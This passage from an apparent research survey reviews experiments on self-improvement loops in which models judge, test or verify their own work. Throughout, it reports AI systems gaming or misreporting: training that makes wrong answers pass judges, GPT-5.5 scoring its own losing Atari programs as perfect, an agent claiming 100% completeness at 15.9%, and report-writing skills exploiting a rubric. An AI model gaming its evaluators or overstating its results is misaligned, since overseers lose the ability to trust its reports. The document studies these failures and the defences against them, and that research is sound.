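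Much of the gap existed before training, when the judge already passed 51 points more answers than were correct. Selection added another 23. To see where the increase came from, let $a$ be accuracy, $T$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $F$ the share of wrong ones. The pass rate is then

$$aT + (1-a)F$$

In one of the three runs, $F$ rose from 65.1% to 90.6% while $T$ stayed at about 96%, so nearly all of the increase came from the judge becoming more likely to accept wrong answers.

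Two controls help identify the cause of the inflation. In the first, Zhou kept the original judge frozen and gave it answers from before and after training. It accepted more of the wrong answers from after training, so the answers themselves had changed. In the second, Zhou ran the same training with the exact check as the reward. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy hardly moved, so the training method alone does not explain the inflation.

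The frozen-judge test also shows that a single pass before training can be a poor predictor of how many wrong answers a judge will accept afterwards. On a smaller set of 128 questions, Zhou compared models of three sizes, each judging its own answers. The 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest before training, accepting 44% of wrong answers, compared with 65% for the 4-billion model and 60% for the 14-billion one. After training it accepted 93%, the most of the three.

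Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model return a short structured answer without its usual reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related test, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers on that test, but few answers were wrong. Zhou's upper bound on the gap is one minus accuracy, because a judge cannot pass more than 100% of answers. The danger is greatest on tasks the generator usually fails, which are also the tasks where developers most want improvement.

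The effect varies between models and between runs. When Zhou used a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two runs it did not rise. A Llama model that started as a stricter judge of its own work showed a smaller effect.

Selection can produce the same inflation without training. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate. When the loop chose a program the judge had accepted from all 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. This experiment is closer to loops that edit prompts or code, which also choose among candidates without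 changing the model's weights.

### The errors that passed every judge

Zhou then gave the mathematics answers to judges that had not been used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs. The strict panel accepts an answer only if Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept it.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the trained model's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
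| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Strict panel | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the loop had consulted only one of them. The rate rose by 25 points for the model's own judge, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama, so the errors carried over only in part. Since accuracy hardly changed, these figures suggest a $\lambda$ in the audit equation of very roughly 0.6 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama.

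The strict panel was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. It rejected 36% of right answers and still accepted 55% of wrong ones, only slightly fewer than Llama accepted alone. Averaged over all three runs, it accepted 65% of wrong answers.

In the run shown, 581 wrong answers passed all three judges. The answers are whole numbers, so a program can confirm that they are wrong. The wrong answers that Qwen accepted after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so padding does not explain why Qwen accepted them. Training produced 255 new cases in which all three judges accepted a wrong answer, and in 117 of those no judge had accepted the answer before training.

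Agreement between the judges explains only part of this failure, which Zhou calls a shared blind spot. If they had erred independently, each at its own high rate, about 497 wrong answers would still have passed all three. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from how often each judge had come to accept these answers. The overlap was stronger in programming, where three judges all accepted 16.4% of wrong programs even before any training, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent errors.

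Using the panel as the training signal raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and that of a Qwen3 14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Zhou proves that no voting rule can avoid this problem if all the judges respond to a common signal of plausibility and an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. The proof does not cover judges that rely on different evidence, such as the results of running the code.

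Some gains measured by one model remain when a different model does the grading. In *Autorubric* (2026), a loop improves written instructions, called a skill, for producing reviews. A Gemini model grades the reviews against a list of specific criteria, and another model revises the skill to address the criteria they fail. When a GPT model graded newly generated reviews, the score still rose from 0.58 to 0.74, close to the 0.78 of a skill curated by experts. However, the two graders may share a bias.

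### Making the judge answer first

The judge in Zhou's experiment could detect most of the errors it accepted. Telling the judge to solve the problem independently before scoring helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-question set. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first, and counted an acceptance only if that answer matched the candidate's. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the candidate's answer.

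Zhou attributes the difference to the judge committing to its own answer, but extra reasoning may explain some of it. In the repeat with Gemma, the verifier that solved each problem had reasoning mode switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had a limit of 256.

When Zhou used this stricter verdict as the training reward, none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs passed. The change prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat.

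The method also needs a judge that can solve the task. In the programming experiment, having an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first reduced the excess pass rate from 38 to 23 points. The same step raised the rate from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. A loop meant to produce work beyond its judge's ability would have the same problem. The method is also harder to apply to reports and essays, because they have no single answer to match.

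### When the evaluator changes

If judges can be fooled, developers can try to improve them while the loop runs, but then scores from different rounds can't be compared directly. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, four language-model reviewers each read 100 papers by the same AI writer. One accepted 86% of them and another accepted 5%. A loop that switched from one of these reviewers to the other would record a large change in acceptance rate even if the writing stayed the same.

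An agent that sets its own standard can make its score meaningless. *Forage V2* (2026) cites an agent that assumed it had found everything there was to find, so it reported 100% completeness when it had found 15.9%.

The argument for changing the evaluator anyway is that a fixed one eventually stops distinguishing between candidates. In a plain-language account of their Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues write that their searches stalled under a fixed evaluator because every candidate came to look about the same. In one such run, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so further improvements in the writing could not have raised the score.

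However, a saturated score doesn't show that the papers were good. A writer can reach 100% by mastering its task or by learning to satisfy its reviewer, and Zhou's model came close with only a fifth of its answers correct. A harder evaluator is useful in either case, but only if someone can check that it is also more accurate.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each version in its archive is a workspace containing an agent that does the task, an evaluator that judges work on that task, and a *meta-agent* that edits the whole workspace. The search therefore produces new evaluators along with new agents.

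The current evaluator stays frozen between checkpoints, and a challenger can replace it only by doing better on the *anchor*, a fixed set of labelled examples. For paper reviewers, the anchor is 100 papers with known accept or reject decisions. For proof graders, it is 100 mathematical proofs with human grades.

To avoid promoting a lucky challenger, the loop compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the distribution

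$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\;1+F)$$

where $S$ and $F$ are the numbers of anchor examples the evaluator judged correctly and incorrectly. A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while an incumbent that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73 and keeps its place. The incumbent also wins ties.

If a challenger wins, the loop deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator but keeps the agents and their saved outputs for re-scoring. The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, which limits total re-scoring to twice the number of evaluations in the run. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

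When the loop compares evaluators on the whole anchor, each replacement must be more accurate on the anchor than the evaluator it replaces. It may not be more accurate on the outputs it will judge during the search. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the loop installed eight code reviewers. Of the seven replacements for which the paper reports results, six accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests. The last reviewer accepted 21% of failing patches but only 35% of passing ones.

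The resulting coding agent solved 23 of the 28 protected tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search with a fixed evaluator. The search produced its winning agent before it installed the last reviewer, so accurate reviewing is unlikely to explain the lead. Work on the reviewer may have improved the coder as well, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed parts that both could use.

### The result without the system's own grader

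Proof writing is a better test of the method, because the search had no executable tests to guide the agent. Three automatic graders marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems, scoring each proof out of 7. The Red Queen search had itself produced one of these graders. The baseline, IMO25, is a hand-built procedure for checking and refining proofs.

| System that wrote the proofs | All three graders | Without the search's own grader |
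|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine (best agent) | 4.33 | 4.03 |
| IMO25 | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Search with a fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 3.60 |

The agent leads IMO25 only when the system's own grader scores the proofs. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the agent's proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of IMO25's proofs.

The search's own grader may still be right, since it agreed with human marks better than the other graders did in a separate test. But the search selected the proof writer using graders from the same run, and that selection was most likely to exploit errors in the writer's favour. The search's own grader may share those errors, so the other two graders are a safer basis for comparison. They still score the agent above the search with a fixed evaluator, but the standard errors of about 0.4 points are as large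 as the difference.

The paper-writing result holds up better. The four reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. Without the reviewer that the Red Queen search produced, the rates were 44% and 26%. But the remaining reviewers are all language models, and no human experts read the papers.

The Red Queen search was also designed to correct reviewers' bias towards AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. In the Red Queen search, each new reviewer earned credit for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The selected reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds, although the correct rate for the human papers was 50%. The equal rates do not show that it can tell good AI-written papers from bad,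 because nobody had labelled those papers and the search treated every such acceptance by the old reviewer as a mistake.

### How much fixed reference a loop needs

A very small set of reference items can help if other checks support it. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. One loop adjusts the combination of detectors to agree with ten reference items, and a second loop uses the resulting evaluator to improve an agent's skills.

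Ten items alone aren't enough to identify a good evaluator. If each had a pass-or-fail label, random guesses would match all ten about once in 1,024 tries, and a long search would find combinations that matched by luck. The method therefore also looks for consensus on unlabelled outputs, and audits the evaluator on other reference items kept out of the search.

Across programming, database queries and report writing, this arrangement produced 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same skill loop achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. Without the safeguards tied to the reference items, the evaluator became a detector that carried no useful information. Even with them, the report-writing skills learned to exploit the rubric. An independent judge caught the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. A further judge then preferred the new reports in 77% of the pairs it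 decided. *Who Grades the Grader?* is thus also evidence that a separate judge can catch errors the loop's own evaluator misses, although Zhou's panel mostly failed to do so.

*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) used a fixed labelled set to improve the written instructions of a judge that checks agents' work. A revision took effect only if it passed a test on that set. On separate cases, the judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and bad work, rose from 0.568 to 0.634. Guessing would score 0.5, so the improved judge was still far from reliable.

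*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the evaluator changes and there is no fixed reference. In its method, MASS, one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model does the tasks, judges the results and proposes improvements. The model first writes a plan for dividing a research task among several copies of itself. It keeps the plan if it rates the output above the best so far, and uses its own comments to write the next plan. After this search, the model ranks 18 attempts at each task in a tournament and is trained on the best. The updated model then takes over all three roles.

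After two cycles, judges from OpenAI and Anthropic preferred the new model's work to the original's in 69.9% of decided comparisons on three new research tasks. The model's own verdicts matched theirs 93% of the time, up from 73%, even though its training contained no examples of judging. This is evidence that an unanchored evaluator need not drift, at least over two cycles.

Results were less favourable on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks have executable tests. The score went from 37.3% to 35.2%, which is flat or slightly lower given a standard deviation of about 2 points across trials. The judges' preference is therefore weak evidence of a general improvement, though the judged gains may still be real, because MASS trained on research tasks and Terminal-Bench measures work in a command-line environment. Lee and colleagues also found that replacing only the evaluator with GPT-5.5 improved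 the search for plans less than replacing both the evaluator and the part that proposes plans, so a better judge alone would not have removed every limit on the loop.

If a fixed reference has biased labels, each new evaluator can learn the bias more accurately and still be promoted. Even good labels limit the evaluator to what they can measure, so Iacob and colleagues suggest using them as a guardrail while other objectives provide the challenge. Repeated use also turns accuracy on the reference into a development score, so the Red Queen Gödel Machine tests its final evaluator on a separate set of labelled examples.

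## Experiments on tests and checks that the system writes for itself

A test that runs the code has an advantage over a model's opinion, since a wrong program cannot pass it just by looking convincing. But whoever writes the test must decide what the code should do. If one model writes both the code and the test, it may misread the task and build the same mistake into both.

### One misreading in two places

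Suppose the task is to count the days in a booking, including both the first day and the last. A model overlooks the word "including" and writes:

```python
def booking_days(first, last):
    return last - first

def test_booking_days():
    assert booking_days(3, 7) == 4
    assert booking_days(10, 12) == 2
    assert booking_days(5, 5) == 0
```

A booking from day 3 to day 7 covers five days, so the function is off by one. The expected values in the test are off by one too, so the test passes. A later candidate that correctly returned `last - first + 1` would fail the test, and a loop that relied on this test would reject the repair as a regression.

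The most common measure of a test suite is its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Here it is 100%. Coverage shows which lines no test runs, but a test can run a line without checking the result. A test that called `booking_days(3, 7)` and ignored the answer would have the same coverage.

*Mutation analysis* can expose tests that check too little. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version, called a *mutant*. If the tests still pass, they cannot detect that fault. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the booking test fail, as it should. Adding 1 to the result also makes it fail, so both mutants count as detected, but the second is the correct program. Mutation analysis treats the original behaviour as correct and measures only whether tests detect changes to it.

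Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing the correct output the *oracle problem*. A partial solution is to check a relation between several outputs, known as a *metamorphic relation*. Splitting a booking in two should not change the total, so the result for days 3 to 7 should equal the sum of the results for days 3 to 5 and days 6 to 7. The faulty function returns 4 for the whole and 2 + 1 for the parts, so the test exposes the error without containing the correct answer. However, a model that treats the last day as the day of departure would probably split the booking into days 3 to 5 and days 5 to 7. The faulty function would then return 4 for the whole and 2 + 2 for the parts, and pass the test.

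### How well models write tests

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which models wrote test inputs for 200 programming contest problems. The official solutions produced the expected outputs. This avoided the oracle problem, since most test cases are wrong when a model writes both the input and the expected output. A model's tests succeeded on a problem only if they caught every incorrect human submission.

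Skill at writing tests did not rise and fall with skill at writing code. Models solved fewer problems as difficulty rose, but their tests were weakest on problems of medium difficulty, which have many edge cases, and improved again on the hardest ones. Giving the models a correct program written by a human improved their tests, but giving them a written explanation of the solution made no noticeable difference. A loop whose generator writes code well may therefore still get poor tests from it.

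The models' incorrect programs also tended to fail the same test cases, while incorrect human programs varied more in which cases they failed. Combining tests from several models gave a more varied set than any one model produced.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether programs were correct. Its accuracy on human-written programs fell as the problems got harder, but its accuracy on its own programs rose again for the hardest problems. They take this as a sign that the model can recognise its own mistakes. However, most of the model's programs for hard problems were wrong, so a judge that marked all of them as wrong would also do well.

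Complete verifiers written by models reject good work more often than they accept bad work. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write a verifier for each of 222 tasks, using only the instructions and environment that a solver would receive. On hidden test solutions, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the incorrect ones but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. In the records that the researchers analysed, at least 88% of each model's false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution they saw. Such a verifier accepts no bad work, but a loop cannot use it to choose between candidates.

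The agents could test their verifiers before submitting them, but Yin and colleagues examined 16 cases in which this testing did not reveal a mistaken rule. In eight of them, the agent tried only solutions that the rule already allowed, which Yin and colleagues call *confirmatory self-testing*. For example, one verifier for a change to Django wrongly restricted which files a solution could edit, but the agent's sample solution passed because it edited a permitted file. More samples of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted its verifier without ever seeing it accept a complete correct solution. Because the researchers selected these 16 cases to explain known failures, the cases do not show how common either pattern is.

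Human-written verifiers also have faults. Before the experiment, Yin and colleagues screened the benchmarks' own verifiers, partly by mutation analysis. They changed one check at a time and required each change to alter the verdict on at least one test solution. The full screening removed 45 of 267 tasks, 35 of them because the verifier counted skipped tests as passes.

### An agent that rewrites its program and its tests

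In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a loop that can change both its program and its tests. The programs play Atari games by following written rules. In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the current program, the tests and their results, then submits new versions of both the program and the tests. The tests give the program a self-score, scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers also measure the program's real performance in hidden games and never show the model the result.

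Seven models each scored their own final programs for five games. Every score was at least 0.70, and most were above 0.90, yet 15 of the 35 programs scored lower in the games than random play. GPT-5.5 gave its programs a perfect score in all five games, including Pong, where its program lost every point, and Seaquest, where its program scored zero.

Many of these programs had never learned to play, so a low final score doesn't prove a regression. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that scored −21, only slightly below the −20.7 of random play. A Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash is clearer evidence of regression. The program's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its test pass rate stayed near 100%.

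The hidden games also differed from those the model could see. For example, a hidden game might repeat the program's previous action instead of taking the new one. These differences may explain some of the gap between the self-score and real performance, and an outside test writer who knew only the ordinary game could have missed them too.

Guo and colleagues compared several ways of protecting the loop. The table gives the final hidden score in Breakout, averaged over three runs. "No weakening" allows only edits that make the tests stricter. "Beat a baseline" requires the candidate to do better than a trivial program on a check the agent writes. "Own-test gate" rejects a candidate that fails the agent's tests, and the loop then restores the last accepted program and its tests.

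| Model | No protection | No weakening | Beat a baseline | Own-test gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
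| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL is the researchers' own remedy. It scores the candidate and the incumbent on a fixed set of hidden games, which are separate from the games used to measure final performance. If the candidate scores $c$ and the incumbent $b$, the loop accepts the candidate when

$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set a margin for small losses. The agent learns only whether the loop accepted its candidate. It keeps its own tests for debugging, but they no longer decide what the loop keeps.

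Forbidding weaker tests did not solve the problem, and four of the six models did worse with that rule than with no protection. An agent can obey the rule by adding strict tests for situations that hardly matter. A candidate that only has to beat a trivial program can still be much worse than the incumbent.

SEAL had the highest average for every model, tied in one case, but the differences are uncertain. Doubao's average of 35.1 comes from three runs whose scores spanned about 52 points, and the methods did not all get the same number of proposals. In a smaller comparison of four models, where every method got the same number, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the own-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The own-test gate achieved about four fifths of SEAL's improvement. Much of the benefit seems to come from being able to reject an edit and restore the previous version, even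 when the decision is based on the agent's own tests.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence visible to the agent. Its false acceptance and false rejection rates must add up to at least $1-\text{TV}$, where TV is the total variation distance between the evidence from harmful candidates and the evidence from the rest (0 means identical and 1 means completely distinct). If the distance is 0.2, at least one of the two rates is 40% or more. The proof does not establish how large the distance is for real self-written tests, but the success of the own-test gate suggests that it is sometimes large.

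In one longer run, SEAL wrongly accepted a candidate whose score on the hidden audit rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL also lacks RRSI's protection against a series of small losses, because it compares each candidate only with the version before it.

### Checks that miss failures after a change in the world

Self-written checks can also run after a program goes into use. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied these *runtime checks*, which monitor a working program and raise an alarm if something seems wrong, in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They kept the program the same and changed its environment, so the experiment did not test whether a loop should accept a new candidate.

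An agent first improves its program over several rounds. The loop keeps a version only if it does the task better, so nothing rewards good checks. The program then runs without calling a language model. Some program formats require checks, and their instructions tell the agent to write one for every condition the program's rules rely on. In most of the experiments, a check raises an alarm when observations contradict it at least three times and more often than they confirm it.

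The experiments covered five domains: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated web service where the program adds and removes servers, and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the programs for the main results. Parts of the study were repeated with six other models.

The researchers used changes such as altering the effect of an action or delaying an observation, and confirmed that the task was still possible. Separate sessions of Codex, which had not seen the programs, wrote all but nine of the changes. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance over ten episodes. Its checks counted as missing the failure if they raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

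| Domain | Failures of Codex programs with checks | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Web service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outcome rule raises an alarm when a program achieves less than half of its usual number of successes, such as rescues in Seaquest. The rule is close to the study's definition of failure, so its low miss rate is not surprising. But the agents could have written a similar rule themselves, and mostly did not. AppWorld programs could not use the rule because they cannot observe whether their report is correct.

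The general monitor learns the normal range of many statistics from 20 earlier runs and raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range. It misses few failures in three domains but also raises alarms after harmless changes. In Seaquest, it raised an alarm in 69% of the cases where a program with checks still worked after a change. In Craftax, it raised one on 68% of days with no change.

The miss rates are less certain than the number of failures suggests, because a few changes caused most of the failures. When Cao and colleagues pooled the programs written under the standard instructions and allowed for variation between both programs and changes, the lower end of the 95% interval for the miss rate was 40% in Seaquest and 8% in Kangaroo. Only the AppWorld interval was entirely above 50%. The researchers had chosen the definition of failure for AppWorld after two earlier definitions produced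 too few failures, so they fixed it in advance for a second study with 16 new programs. The checks in those programs missed 95% of 112 failures.

Codex could usually repair a failure once someone called it back, even without being told what had changed. It repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the web service and all 55 in AppWorld, counting programs that had no checks. Two of the open models rarely repaired failures in the web service.

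To estimate how much missed alarms reduced performance, the researchers replayed recorded results as ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. In failing Seaquest deployments, the programs achieved 35% of their normal total if nobody called the agent, 46% if their own checks called it and 81% if the general monitor did. A perfect repairer in place of Codex would have added only about one percentage point if the program's own checks still triggered the repairs.

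### Why the checks stayed silent

One Codex program for Seaquest checked that the number of divers on board rose when the submarine reached a diver. After a change that made divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check neither passed nor failed, while rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero. The check was correct, but the program had no check for whether the submarine was still reaching divers.

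To test whether such gaps explained the missed failures, Cao and colleagues left the programs unchanged and added checks on more of the recorded data. Each added check tracked one statistic of one recorded variable. The table includes only failures for which enough unrelated statistics were available, and the web service row pools programs by all seven models.

| Share of failures missed | Original checks | With informative statistics | With as many unrelated ones |
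|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 4% | 50% |
| Web service | 65% | 4% | 63% |
| Kangaroo | 48% | 20% | 48% |

The number of additional checks therefore mattered less than whether they covered something the change affected. Choosing the informative statistics required knowing about the change, but adding 32 statistics at random worked about as well, leaving 4%, 4% and 15% of failures missed. The results show that the records contained signs of most failures, but not that an agent would find those signs unaided.

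Cao and colleagues compare this idea with *checked coverage*, a measure that Schuler and Zeller proposed in 2011. Under this measure, a line of code counts as covered only if it runs and affects a result that the test checks.

The agents' instructions also had a large effect. In a new experiment, the researchers added a paragraph explaining that nobody would watch the deployed program and that only a broken check could call the agent back for repairs. For Codex, the share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The researchers had predicted that programs written with these instructions would still miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and 50% in AppWorld.

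All 16 informed Seaquest programs checked that rescues continued within a time limit, and none of the standard programs did. Without those checks, the informed programs would have missed 70% of their failures, so their other checks were no better than before. In AppWorld, the informed programs compared different ways of obtaining the same information, such as requesting a filtered list from the service and filtering the full list themselves. These comparisons are metamorphic relations, which don't require the correct report to be known.

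In AppWorld, three open models gained little from the same paragraph. Qwen3.8-27B missed 84% of failures with the paragraph and 94% without it, Mistral-Medium-3.5 missed 87% with it and 51% without, and gemma-4-31B missed 100% with it and 86% without. Mistral's 51% is misleading because half of its programs without the paragraph raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed.

Asking for broad coverage did not work either. For Seaquest, the researchers told Codex to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. The monitors caught every failure but also raised alarms in 99.8% of normal episodes.

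These miss rates do not apply to acceptance tests. A bad edit may cause different failures from a change in the environment, and an acceptance test can compare a candidate directly with the incumbent, which these checks could not do. The coverage problem does apply to them, since no test can detect the loss of something it does not examine. A loop that rewards only task performance may also produce weak acceptance tests, and explaining a test's purpose may help. Cao and colleagues did not test either idea on acceptance tests, or try a loop that selects versions by how well each version's checks detect failures.

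### How a growing test suite can drift

A loop that writes tests in every round also has to decide which ones to keep. If it keeps only those the current program passes, it can discard tests that reveal existing faults. Suppose a model writes 100 tests, and ten of them examine behaviour the program gets wrong. Five of those ten have the correct expected output, and the other five repeat the program's mistake. The remaining 90 tests are correct and pass.

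| Tests | Number | Result | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | 90 | pass | 90 |
| Faulty behaviour, correct expected output | 5 | fail | 0 |
| Faulty behaviour, same mistake in the test | 5 | pass | 5 |

The loop deletes the only five tests that could have exposed the faults. The program then scores 95 out of 95 on the remaining suite, while a candidate that fixes everything scores 90. If the loop repeats this filtering after each accepted change, any new fault the change introduces can also become part of the expected behaviour.

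Deleting every failing test is harmful for this reason, but keeping them all would also cause problems. A test written by a model may fail because its expected output is wrong, as most expected outputs were for the contest problems that Zhang, Ma and colleagues studied. To tell a bad test from a bad program, the loop needs a trusted source for the correct answer.

This account of filtering is an argument that these studies do not test directly. None of them counts how often an agent deletes a correct test because the agent's program fails it, or follows the effect over many rounds. The closest evidence comes from the Atari experiment, which barred the agent from weakening tests. Real performance still stayed poor, so a test suite can become misleading even under such a rule.

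Some evidence on tests written for known faults comes from Cao and colleagues, who showed Codex up to three recorded failures of its Seaquest program and asked it to write a monitor. These monitors missed 4% of failures from changes Codex had seen, compared with 18% for monitors written without examples. For unseen changes, they missed 19%, compared with 28%. Three sessions broke down and were rerun, and counting them as misses, as the researchers had planned, raises the figure for unseen changes from 19% to 24%. A loop that adds a test after every failure may therefore become good at preventing old faults from returning but remain much weaker against new ones.

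But drift is not inevitable. In the web service, the checks improved along with the program, although the loop never selected for better checks. They missed 95% of failures in the first generation of Codex programs, 79% in the second and 64% in the third. This evidence comes from only one domain and concerns checks on a running program.

### Keeping test writing separate from scoring

Filtering tests by whether they pass is much safer when a trusted program already exists. *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that improves written descriptions of existing code. A model rewrites the code from the descriptions and revises the descriptions when the new code fails. Another step generates tests from the original program and keeps only those that the original passes. This filter removes tests with wrong expected outputs without favouring the rewritten code.

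The loop sees only these generated tests, and separate hidden tests measure the final result. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94.9% of 247 functions, classes and methods passed all their hidden tests. The hidden tests also exposed regressions in other methods. GEPA, a general method for improving prompts, reached a pass rate of 37% with GPT-4o and then fell to 24%, because it moved to a worse version and could not go back to its best one. A simpler method, which revised one randomly chosen description at a time, varied between about 45% and 54%, because changing one description could break code written from another.

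SpecForge handles such trade-offs by keeping several versions in an archive. It adds a new version unless an existing one does at least as well on every part of the program, so the loop can still build on a version that fixes one function and breaks another. The strongest competing method, DocSearch, rejects any edit that makes any part worse. DocSearch solved 82% to 90% of the parts, depending on the model, and SpecForge solved 89% to 95%. The two methods differ in other ways, but removing the archive from SpecForge also lowered its score by 5.2 points in a test on half of the modules.

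SpecForge's tests treat the original program as correct, so they would preserve any faults it already has. Its approach also cannot supply tests for behaviour that no existing program has.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) addresses tasks that have no reference program. The system writes a verifier from the task description and the starting environment, before any candidate exists. The code that generates the verifier has no access to the official tests or the labels used for scoring. The agent receives a list of the evidence the verifier will get, along with rules that require judging results rather than implementation details. When the verifier can see changes in the environment, it gives them priority over a candidate's claims. In one customer service task, another system's verifier accepted a conversation because it contained a date of birth, although the database had no record of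 an identity check. Veritas's verifier rejected the same conversation.

The table compares the verifiers' verdicts with official verdicts that had passed further checks. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Missing verdicts count as errors. All the systems use the same language model.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven general-purpose systems |
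|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Code repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Science tasks (TB-Science) | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The first two rows are development scores, since Zhang, Bai and colleagues used the same tasks to design and tune Veritas. They added the other two benchmarks only after settling the main design, so those results are better evidence. Agreement is much lower on those two benchmarks. Veritas's advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own Codex system did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks that the researchers could compare.

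Veritas prevents a verifier from copying a particular candidate's mistakes, but it cannot prevent the verifier and the candidate from misreading the task in the same way. If the model that wrote the verifier later writes the candidate, it may overlook the same word in the instructions, as in the booking example. Using a different model might help, but less so if the two models tend to make the same errors.

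Veritas's verifiers were more often too strict than too lenient. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In an improvement loop, verifiers this strict would reject many real improvements and favour candidates that happen to take the form they check for. Zhang, Bai and colleagues have not yet tested the verifiers in such a loop.

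## Reports from loops and release gates in use

Each experiment described so far isolates one part of a loop. A case report follows a whole system through a long run, including faults that nobody set out to study. It can show that a failure happens and, if the developers kept good records, how it happened. But developers choose which runs to write up and nobody counts the rest, so case reports can't show how often such failures happen.

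### A kitchen robot that never finished its task

The most detailed report, *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), describes a loop in which coding agents rewrite the software that controls a simulated robot. The robot's main task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a kitchen counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. The loop ran for 123 rounds over several weeks.

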